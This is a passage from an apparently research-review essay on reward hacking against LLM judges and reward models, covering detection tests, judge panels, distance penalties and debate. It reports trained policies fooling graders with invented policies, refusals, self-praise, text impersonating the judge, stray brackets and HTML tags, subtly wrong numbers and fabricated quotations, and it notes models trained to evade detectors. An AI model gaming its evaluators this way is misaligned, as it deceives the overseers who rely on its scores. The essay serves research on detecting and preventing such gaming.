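If a judge accepts manipulative outputs, a developer can collect them, label them as bad and train the judge to reject them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to automatically find outputs that a reward model wrongly scores highly. Adding these outputs to the training data made the reward model more robust and led to better policies.

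*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate auditor. One model looks for exploits, and the auditor learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations. Later training reduces the reward for answers that the auditor flags. Exploits transferred between domains, but an auditor trained in one domain also helped in others. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies an adversarial process to rubrics, after finding that rubrics written by a language model could give full reward to poor answers.

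Developers of prompted judges more often add a warning to the instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by He and colleagues, who saw policies write long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric graders and proposed criteria against this behaviour. Warnings were not enough in Liu's experiment, where the judge's prompt already told it to penalize outputs written to get a high score, in wording based on exploits from preliminary runs. After finding the new exploit, the researchers added rules against it and reformatted and restructured the prompt, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. They suggest adversarial training as future work.

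Blocking a single exploit may delay exploitation only briefly. In two of Lyu's runs, a fixed rule rejected the non-answer that the policy had previously settled on, and the policy settled on another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had on the first. In two other runs, the rule rejected the non-answer that the judge accepted most often. The policy still settled on the same non-answer as it had without the rule, because it rarely produced the rejected one.

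The inverse relationship between reward rate and time suggests how many exploits to block. Suppose the three most productive exploits initially earn 4, 3.6 and 0.4 rewards per step. Blocking the first delays exploitation by only about 11%. Blocking the first two makes it take about ten times as long, which may be longer than the training run. This assumes that blocking an exploit doesn't make the policy produce the others more often. The judge's developer therefore has to address all the common exploits together, but not every possible one.

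Another option is to keep training the judge while the policy learns. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge estimates the probability that an answer came from a collection of good reference answers, and this estimate is the policy's only reward. Policies trained this way matched or exceeded those trained with checkable rewards in arithmetic, coding and chemistry, and continuing to train the judge was one of the key ingredients. However, the policy is rewarded for resembling the reference answers, so a research grant abstract that earns a high reward may still describe a poor project. In a separate experiment on such abstracts, the policy was better than strong language models at writing ones that passed as real, both with LLM judges and with human experts.

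Adversarial training can also make a judge reject good answers. Refusing is sometimes right, so a judge that learned from Liu's examples to penalize every refusal would push policies toward answering dangerous requests. The training data need to include justified refusals as well as manipulative ones.

Højmark and colleagues point out that penalizing an exploit may teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader penalizes that exploit in this setting. The model would then behave better where it expects the penalty, but it would still tend to follow the grader.

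### Keeping the judge or its criteria secret

Keeping the judge secret is most useful against outside parties. A writer who can run a copy of an editor's judge can test fifty drafts and submit the one it overrates most. Without a copy, the writer has to guess which draft the judge would overrate most. Secrecy protects less if the editor returns a score for every submission, because the writer can then compare versions.

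A policy in training gets feedback through the judge's scores. Liu's policies learned to manipulate the judge from the effects of those scores, without seeing its instructions. Lyu's policies submitted 76,800 answers in a full run, and a few hundred accepted non-answers were enough to establish an exploit. Hiding the judge's prompt therefore offers little protection when the policy is rewarded with the judge's scores.

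A developer can instead use a second judge only for testing. This would catch exploits specific to the first judge, but not those that work on both. GPT-4.1 had no part in training Liu's policies, and its instructions, requests and format differed from those of the single-score judge, but it still preferred the manipulative outputs.

Hiding criteria has similar limits. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the judge applies a random five at each step. An answer's expected score is the same as if the judge applied all ten, so an answer that deceives the judge on every criterion still has the highest expected score. Criteria that the developer never uses in training are more informative. If the policy improves on the training criteria and gets worse on the hidden ones, the developer knows something is wrong. But text that persuades the judge to approve the whole answer can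 raise the scores on the hidden criteria too.

### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

Liu's group discovered the exploit by reading outputs, after two automatic judges had missed it. Reading works best on high-scoring outputs. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs contain a manipulative passage, and all of them rank in the top 5% by score. A person who reads 20 random outputs has an 18% chance of seeing at least one manipulative passage. If the person instead reads 20 random outputs from the top 5%, where one in five is manipulative, the chance is 99%.

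This advantage disappears once nearly every output gets the maximum score, as happened late in Liu's runs. By then the exploit may be common enough to appear in any sample, but the policy has already learned it. Regularly reading a few top-scoring outputs can catch the exploit while it is still rare enough to remove by returning to an earlier version of the policy.

People easily notice an unjustified refusal. Wang's policies learned to produce ordinary-looking solutions with one wrong number, which people are less likely to notice unless they work through the problem themselves. People can also reward appearances. Gao's group mention a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. To judge outputs like these, people need a correct answer for comparison, a test, or enough time to check the work.

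## Telling the effects apart and ranking them by strength of optimization

All four effects can leave a winning answer worse than its score suggests, so finding such an answer isn't enough to identify which effect occurred. Each effect has a test, but every test can also come out positive for another reason. All the tests need some measure of true quality, at least for a small sample of answers.

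### Scoring the winner again

Scoring the winner a second time tests for a regressional effect. Suppose the editor's drafts average 6 and the winner scored 9. Half of the variance in the judge's scores comes from quality, 30% from the judge's fixed errors about particular drafts, and 20% from variation between repeats. If all three are normal and independent, a second score from the same judge will average 8.4, because only the variation between repeats goes away. A grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's will give 7.5 on average, which is the draft's expected quality. A different judge that shares half of the fixed-error variance will give about 8 on average, so the score will fall by only 70% of the inflation.

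Different judges share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Under the standard formula for k equally correlated measurements, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share.

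Both the regressional effect and a misleading passage can lower an essay's score when a person regrades it, so the size of the drop is more informative. If the editor's ordinary drafts imply an expected quality of 7.5 for a score of 9, and human graders consistently give such winners a 5, normal errors can't be the whole explanation.

### Comparing early and late outputs

To look for an extremal effect, a developer can keep the judge fixed and compare its errors on outputs from before optimization with its errors on outputs from late in optimization. A higher error rate alone is weak evidence of an extremal effect, because the judge's false-positive rate also rises when the policy writes more of the wrong answers that the judge already accepted before optimization. This is mostly what Wang observed.

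A more revealing test is to take answers to one prompt from early and late in training that all scored 9, and grade them by hand. Best-of-n can't change the average quality of answers with a given score, because it chooses only by score. The exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't change it either, because it multiplies the probability of all answers with the same score by the same factor. If the late 9s are worse than the early ones, training has done something other than select by score. It may have reached unfamiliar answers, added a feature the judge overrates, or learned to mislead the judge.

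The developer can search a few thousand early answers for any that resemble the late ones. If the judge already overrated those, the error was there from early on and has become more common. The developer also has to compare early and late answers to the same prompts. Early answers scored 9 may come mostly from easy prompts, and late ones from both easy and hard prompts, which would lower the average quality of the 9s even if nothing had changed on any single prompt.

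With best-of-n, this comparison never shows a change, so it can't detect an extremal effect. The developer instead has to check whether the highest-scoring answers are better than those just below them.

### Changing a feature and removing a message

A developer can test for a causal effect by adding the suspected feature to ordinary answers, keeping the content the same, and having both the judge and a person grade the two versions. If only the judge's score rises, the judge overrates the feature. This test doesn't show whether optimization made the feature more common, so the developer has to check that too.

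The main risk is that the edit changes more than the feature being tested. A model that adds headings to an answer may correct a mistake at the same time, as may have happened in Su's reformatting experiment. A large edit can also turn a causal test into an extremal one. Adding two headings tests whether headings raise the judge's score, but adding twenty produces a document unlike any the policy normally writes.

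An effect is adversarial if an answer's success depends on addressing or misleading the grader. The manipulative answers in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* combined a refusal, an invented policy and self-praise. One could remove each part in turn and score what remains. One could also tell the judge that no such policy exists. If the score then falls sharply, it depended on the judge treating the policy as real.

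A collapse doesn't prove deception, because a judge that accepted an honest arithmetic mistake will also reject it once given the right answer. Text addressed to a grader, such as a sentence listing which requirements an answer meets, can also be useful to a reader.

The test also can't show why a policy produced the text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy that fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter judge by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags to its mathematics answers. If removing them lowers the score, the score depended on misleading the judge, but the policy could easily have learned to add them by trial and error. To find out whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader, one has to change those beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did.

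### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, automate the causal test for formatting. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes ten altered versions of an answer. Five change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and keep the length within 5%. The other five paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, and keep the format. If Δf is the average drop in the judge's score after the format changes and Δc the average drop after the content changes, the test computes

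G = Δf / (Δf + Δc)

with a small constant added to the denominator, and flags the answer if G is above 0.6.

In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, a repetitive summary full of bullet points got 8.2 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Its Δf was 0.31 and its Δc was −0.12, so G is about 1.6. A concise summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its Δf was 0.08 and its Δc was 0.15, so G is about 0.35. G can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that they give for it whenever a change raises the score, and it becomes erratic when the two drops nearly cancel. Using the difference Δf − Δc instead would avoid this.

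Automatic checks discard altered versions whose meaning seems to have changed. About 94% of the format changes and 92% of the content changes pass, and people considered 87% of a sample equivalent to the original. These checks create a problem for the content changes, because a paraphrase with the same meaning shouldn't lose points even if the original fully deserved its score. Δc may therefore be close to zero for an excellent answer, and the test could flag that answer just because the judge also gives it points for its headers.

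Three people labelled the 1,200 pairs of answers in the validation data for language models. The pairs cover four tasks, two sizes of Llama-3, two training methods and two judges. A separate version for games, simulated robots and similar environments reached 78.4% precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and 81.7% recall (the share of real cases that it flags) on 2,156 labelled episodes.

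In their abstract, Akter's group report that their detector has a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% for language models. These are also the figures for a single combination, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on summarization and GPT-4 was the judge. The overall figures in the appendix are 71.7% and 75.2%. If 17.1% of the 1,200 cases involve gaming, as reported, then at the overall rates the detector would catch about 154 of 205, miss 51, and wrongly flag about 61 others.

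All of these language-model figures describe a combination of three detectors. Besides the stress test, one detector tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores during training, and another checks whether the reasoning in an answer is valid. Removing the stress test lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. The recall figures for different kinds of gaming show what each detector contributes:

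| Kind of gaming | Stress test | Correlation tracker | All three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test can therefore attribute an inflated score to formatting, but a negative result provides little information about other causes. For example, an invented citation remains however the text is reformatted, so it continues to affect the score. The correlation tracker detects more kinds of failure but can't tell them apart, because any of the four effects can lower the correlation. It also seems to need regular human scores, although Akter and colleagues present human labels as necessary mainly for calibration.

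The combined detector held up fairly well on new kinds of alteration, such as reordering sentences or making the tone more casual, with an F1 score of 0.709. Models trained to evade the stress test reduced precision to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%. In training runs of ten checkpoints, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

### Why optimization strength has no common unit

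Ranking the effects by optimization strength requires a measure of strength, and KL divergence is only suitable for comparisons within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n did, both to improve quality and to overoptimize. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the policy from the previous step.

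KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the score. Suppose a draft has 30 places where the original policy chose between two equally good words with equal probability. A policy that always picks the first word has moved 30 · log 2 = 20.8 nats from the original, although neither score nor quality has changed. Best-of-n would need about 3 billion samples to reach the same divergence. Conversely, Gao's group point out that a tiny, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while producing little divergence.

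Their data suggest the judge's score as an alternative measure of optimization strength. When they plotted true quality against the score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between score and quality and peaked at a higher quality. The score is a less useful measure for an LLM judge with a bounded scale, because a policy can keep changing after nearly all its answers have the maximum score.

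Training steps are not comparable across studies either. A full run by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps and 76,800 scored answers, while Liu's longest runs had 1,200 steps and at least 1.2 million scored answers. A ranking can at most predict which effect appears first when somebody applies one method more strongly to the same policy and judge.

### A rare exploit among ordinary answers

A simple mixture model shows why a failure can be invisible at a small n and dominate at a large one. Suppose that a share ε of the policy's ordinary answers are exploits, meaning bad answers that score higher than all others. Best-of-n picks an exploit if at least one of the n samples is one, which happens with probability

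1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, best-of-n produces an exploit 0.4% of the time at n = 4, 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1000. A policy that always produces exploits must diverge from the original policy by at least log(1/ε), or 6.9 nats. One that produces them half the time must diverge by at least 2.8 nats. Best-of-n reaches 50% at n = 693, but with a divergence of about 5.5 nats, because it also selects among the ordinary answers.

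To compare exploits with noise, assume that score and quality are normal among the ordinary answers to a prompt, with a correlation of 0.5, and that an exploit is three standard deviations worse than the average answer. In the table, the loss from noise is how far the winner would fall short of a perfect judge's choice if there were no exploits. The loss from exploits is the further reduction they cause. All values except the percentages are in standard deviations of quality:

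| n | Chance of picking an exploit | Loss from noise | Loss from exploits | Winner's quality relative to the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.51 | 0.01 | +0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.06 | +0.82 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.17 | 0.26 | +0.91 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.41 | 1.00 | +0.42 |
| 1000 | 63.2% | 1.62 | 2.92 | −1.30 |

From n = 4 to n = 1000, the loss from noise roughly triples and the loss from exploits grows about 200-fold. Exploits cause the larger loss from about n = 400. Quality peaks earlier, near n = 50, because exploits reverse the gains that noise only slows.

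The calculation depends on how common the exploit is, and is the same whether the exploit is a padded essay, a string of brackets or a message to the grader. If one answer in ten were an exploit, exploits would cause a larger loss than noise even at n = 2.

An ordinary check of the judge can easily miss a rare exploit. If the editor finds no exploits in 200 drafts, ε could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, best-of-64 would pick an exploit 62% of the time.

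In reinforcement learning, the policy also has to produce an exploit often enough for training to reinforce it. Lyu's group tested this with a judge designed to accept every answer that didn't put its final result in the required box. They first taught one policy to write such non-answers occasionally, and it began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. A policy without this preparation produced only five non-answers in 76,800 samples (an ε of about 0.007%) and never began to exploit the judge. If those five had outscored all other answers, best-of-1000 would have picked one about 6% of the time, so a large search can find an exploit that a training run never learns.

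### Do the effects appear in a fixed order?

One plausible order starts with noise at small n, followed by features that the judge systematically overrates, then by unfamiliar outputs, and finally by deception after long training or search. There is some evidence for each step:

- **Noise.** In Landesberg's best-of-4 selection, ties and a weak within-prompt correlation account for most of the missing gain. The study did not examine larger n or a changing policy.
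- **Overrated features.** Two rounds of self-play were enough for Zhou's policy to learn plausible-looking errors that also convinced other judges.
- **Unfamiliar outputs.** This step has the weakest support, because it rests on Gao's untested explanation for the eventual decline in quality.
- **Deception.** The Llama policy trained with Liu's 4B reasoning judge became manipulative, and its reference scores rose sharply only late in training.

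These experiments used different policies, judges and tasks, and none followed a single policy through all four stages. Several results contradict the proposed order. Zhou found a large gap between acceptance and correctness at best-of-16 without any training, where the order predicts mostly noise. Some of the reward models that Gui and colleagues examined made programming answers worse with any amount of selection. Wang's policies exploited errors the judges already made, without a first stage in which accuracy clearly improved.

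The policy that added brackets and HTML tags is another exception. The judge's scores rose sharply and the policy's test accuracy peaked early in training, even though the judge could see the correct answer, so strange outputs don't always require long optimization. The ranking fails completely for outside writers, because an editor who receives a single manipulative essay hasn't optimized anything, while the writer optimized it beforehand.

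The mixture model can explain both the order and the exceptions. Noise affects every answer, many ordinary answers have features that a judge overrates, and elaborate deception is rare in the outputs of an untrained policy. The failures that start out rarest need the most optimization, whatever their category. A weak judge that accepts stray HTML tags changes the order because the policy only has to produce a few such tags by chance to start earning rewards.

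Long training can also reach outputs that the model almost never produced at the start, if it can build them in stages. Liu's trained model might first have learned to refuse, then to cite a policy, and then to praise its own answer, with each addition raising the score. This is speculation, but it would explain how training could produce a combination that best-of-n would almost never find.

The order is therefore a reasonable first guess for an ordinary policy and a fairly good judge, but it can't replace a search for exploits among the highest-scoring answers, even when n is small.

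### Objections to the four categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional effect isn't an example of Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, height is still as good a measure of ability as it was before anyone used it to choose players. Choosing by height gives imperfect results only because height was always an imperfect measure. On this view, Goodhart's law should cover only failures beyond this unavoidable error.

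Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Whether the regressional effect qualifies depends on the statistic used. Suppose scores and quality have a correlation of 0.71 among all the editor's drafts. In the normal model, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth is only about 0.38, because their scores differ so little. But the regression line stays the same, so each extra point of score still predicts the same gain in quality. The essay mentions the falling correlation but expresses doubt that the taxonomy's definition refers to it.

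The category is useful in practice because a developer has to know how much of a shortfall ordinary noise would produce before blaming any of the other effects.

Sources also disagree about whether the regressional effect is avoidable. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, while Demski and Garrabrant consider it the easiest of the four to overcome, by using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because Bayesian reasoning corrects the estimate of the winner's quality without making the judge more accurate. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid, but accepts that the regressional effect is unavoidable under unconstrained optimization.

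The essay that makes the basketball argument also objects that "adversarial" is too broad, but on reflection it accepts the category and suggests dividing it. A reward can have an unforeseen maximum, like the non-answers that Lyu's judges accepted. Even if the maximum is in the right place, the reward can create bad incentives before the agent reaches it. In the essay's example, an agent learned to leave a room immediately because staying risked penalties. The models that learned to say "I don't know" under Yue and Vance's strict judges are a close parallel. A third kind of failure corrupts the information that the evaluator receives, as an invented policy does.

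In a reply, Manheim acknowledges that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. Manheim's later work concludes that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This also answers the complaint that the categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that the effects often occur together. "Adversarial" describes who or what caused a failure, while the other three labels describe how it happened. Liu's exploit can be adversarial because it manipulates the judge, causal because the added text raises the score without helping the reader, and extremal because the original policy rarely refused harmless requests. In such a case, asking which tests come out positive is more useful than asking for the one correct label.

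Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, classifies failures by which part of a causal diagram was wrong: which variables influence which, the shape of an influence, or the distribution of the random parts. Heavy-tailed errors, which fit awkwardly into the original four categories, fit naturally into the last of these. The typology also distinguishes diagrams that were wrong from the start, those that became outdated, and those that failed because of the intervention itself. For LLM judges, this separates errors the judge already had, which Wang's policies exploited, from errors that appear only on new kinds of output.

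Mateusz explains the regressional effect as the intervention changing the measure directly, rather than through the goal. This explanation fits a policy that learns to pad its essays, but not best-of-n, where nobody intervenes on the drafts and the judge's scores are already noisy before selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead distinguish two versions of the law by outcome. Under the weak version, further optimization is useless for the true goal, and under the strong version it harms that goal. They prove that the tail of the difference between goal and measure determines which version applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign version and formalizes the law without assuming independence. Independence fails in the mixture model, where the judge greatly overrates only bad answers.

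A developer who classifies the effects by outcome can tell when to stop optimizing but not what to repair, because padding and deception can lower an essay's quality by the same amount.

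## Judge panels, distance penalties, stronger judges and fixed checks

Identifying which Goodhart effect is present takes time and graded answers, so developers often skip that step and apply a general remedy. They add more judges, keep the policy close to its starting point, use a stronger judge, or let fixed rules overrule the judge. Each remedy addresses only some of the effects.

### What a panel averages away

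Suppose m judges score the same draft and the editor uses the average. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

For ρ = 0.35 and m = 3, the variance is σ²(0.35 + 0.65/3), or 0.57σ², so the panel is equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot reduce the variance below 0.35σ², while three independent judges would reduce it to 0.33σ².

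In the normal model, a judge whose error variance equals the variance in quality achieves 71% of the possible gain from best-of-n. Three such judges with an error correlation of ρ = 0.35 would achieve 80%, and an unlimited number would achieve 86%.

The formula treats each judge's error as the sum of a part C that all the judges share, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that judge. Averaging reduces only the second part. In the example, C accounts for 35% of one judge's error variance but 62% of the panel's. When a panel picks the wrong essay, it is therefore more likely than a single judge to have made an error that another LLM judge would also make.

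The editor could instead use the lowest score on the panel. This penalizes drafts the judges disagree on, but it doesn't help when all of them overrate a draft.

### How much judges share

Researchers first tested panels using reward models with a numerical output head. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) followed Gao's design and concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimization, but more recent work on LLM judges is less encouraging.

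Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about sentences. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they picked the more plausible of two explanations. The reference measure was the majority view of 100 people per question:

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of the majority of nine | Accuracy of the best single judge |
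|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

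These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. Kohli used the human labels to identify the best judge, and a developer may not have such labels. Many of the questions are also ambiguous, so if nine judges agree on a defensible minority view, the calculation counts nine shared errors. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on those human votes.

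Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors are still correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher error correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Their panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Individually, the three averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, and their majority vote reached 93.3%.

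The errors of frontier judges and small open models correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's accuracy of 91.5% was below that of the three frontier judges. The variance formula assumes equally good judges, and a much weaker judge can add more error than its independence removes. On a set of safety questions where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested.

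A single model can also imitate a panel. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on discussions between several strong models, and it beat specialized judges of up to 70 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They did not optimize a policy against it. Its simulated panellists share the same weights, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

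Panels therefore help against regressional error and against features or exploits that affect only one member. They fail when members share a weakness, as happened with Zhou's panel and Yue and Vance's majority vote. A policy trained against a majority vote of five needs favorable votes from only three judges. The average correlation can be a misleading measure of shared weakness. In simulations by Hossain and colleagues, errors concentrated in a subgroup of judges made majority decisions worse while the measured correlation fell.

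### Distance penalties

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. True quality followed the same curve against KL divergence in every run. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on that curve, so the effect resembled early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score without raising true quality, widening the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

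If the penalty only determines a point on the curve, the developer still needs to know where the curve peaks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument that a KL penalty limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves, but doesn't correct the faulty score. In Liu's experiments, none of the four penalty strengths prevented overoptimization.

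How much a distance limit protects depends on how common the failure is at the start. To raise the share of answers with some fault from ε to p, a policy must move at least

p · log(p/ε) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

nats. Within a limit of 1 nat, a policy can raise an exploit from one answer in 1,000 to about 22% of its answers, and a fault from a quarter of its answers to about 91%. Reinforcement learning often moves much further. At 10 nats, a policy could produce nothing but an exploit that began in one answer in 22,000. A tight limit therefore offers some protection against rare exploits and unfamiliar answers, and very little against padding or plausible arithmetic mistakes.

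A different penalty may do better than stopping early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lets the policy move freely but penalizes steep regions of the score. Training maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. The reasoning is that true quality usually changes gradually between similar answers. If the score jumps between two of them, it is probably wrong about at least one.

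In the run where a policy fooled a small judge with brackets and HTML tags, the gradient grew sharply just as true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing the gradient prevented the collapse. It also outperformed a KL penalty, both with reward models and with rule-based rewards.

Its theory doesn't cover errors that are spread evenly, such as those of a judge that adds half a point for every extra paragraph, because there is no steep region to avoid. The assumption that quality changes gradually is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, although the mathematics experiments succeeded anyway.

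### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a rule for stopping optimization before true quality can fall. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. Average reward is a linear function of this point, so the score and true quality each rise fastest in a particular direction.

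Suppose the angle between these two directions is at most θ, and training currently moves at an angle φ to the score's direction. Its angle to the direction of true quality is then at most φ + θ. True quality is certain to rise as long as this sum is below 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

The left side is the score's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible gain. With θ = 30°, the developer should stop once the score rises at less than half the fastest rate. This tends to happen late in training. At first the policy can move straight in the direction that raises the score fastest, but no action can have a negative frequency, so the policy runs into limits and has to turn.

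Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, this never happened, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is this large because the rule has to allow for the worst true reward within the angle θ, and the actual one is usually not that bad.

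Nobody has shown that the rule works for a language model and an LLM judge. The "situations" would be all possible unfinished texts, so a developer could only estimate the policy's position from samples. The angle is harder to estimate because it also depends on texts unlike any of the editor's 200 graded drafts. If the editor's value for θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Larger judges, longer reasoning and reference answers

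A more accurate judge reduces regressional error almost by definition, and Landesberg's comparison of six judges showed the expected gain in best-of-n. Its effect on the other Goodhart mechanisms is less certain. In experiments by Gao and Liu, larger scorers only delayed overoptimization, and Liu's reasoning judges rewarded manipulative answers. Liu's group also needed as many servers to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

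A judge with a reference answer can still make mistakes when comparing a response to it, as GPT-4o did in Su's experiment and the small judge did when brackets and HTML tags misled it. Zhou's rule of committing to an answer first makes such mistakes less likely, because only the final answers count.

### Debate

Debate leaves the judge unchanged but gives it an opponent's objections to read. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy first writes a solution as the solver, then acts as a critic and argues briefly that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share r of votes that accept the answer, and the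 critic's is 1 − r.

Training with the judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on held-out problems. Debate reached 74.7% and training with the answer key 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone but held steady under debate. That stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks.

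The policies trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge, or a critic, inside their solutions. Such text appeared in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's own replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Averaging eight votes did not stop this. The policies trained with debate did not show the same behaviour late in training, though they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

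Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The policy then exploited the judge faster. In this case, letting the solver answer the critic nearly restored the accuracy that ordinary debate had reached with the stronger judge.

Two other changes made things worse. Having the judge compare two solutions, which had reduced ties in Landesberg's tests, led to faster exploitation than having it judge one at a time. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after that peak.

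The critic is a second party with an incentive to mislead the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic stopped admitting when a solution was correct, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic's spurious objections did fool the judge, although the solver's accuracy rose.

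Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. Kenton's group cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run at the same slow pace without a critic would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic. The experiment also covers only mathematics, where an objection is either right or wrong, whereas a critic of the editor's essays could always find something to object to.

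### Do benchmark scores predict robustness?

A developer choosing a stronger judge will probably look at benchmark scores, but judges rank differently on different benchmarks. Qian and colleagues reported that the judge Skywork-Critic-70B scored 90.5% on RewardBench and 65.8% on the harder JudgeBench.

The scores are also weak predictors of what happens under optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different overoptimization. Slides on the paper suggest that Goodhart effects beyond the regressional type may be responsible. This is plausible because accuracy on ordinary answers mainly measures the error that causes the regressional effect. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also observe in *RewardBench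 2* that better evaluation has not brought equal improvements in how well reward models work in use.

Gao's group found weak evidence pointing the other way. Their reward models with equal loss on held-out data were about equally robust, regardless of size or amount of training data. But those models shared an architecture and learned from the same source of labels, so they differed much less than the judges a developer chooses between.

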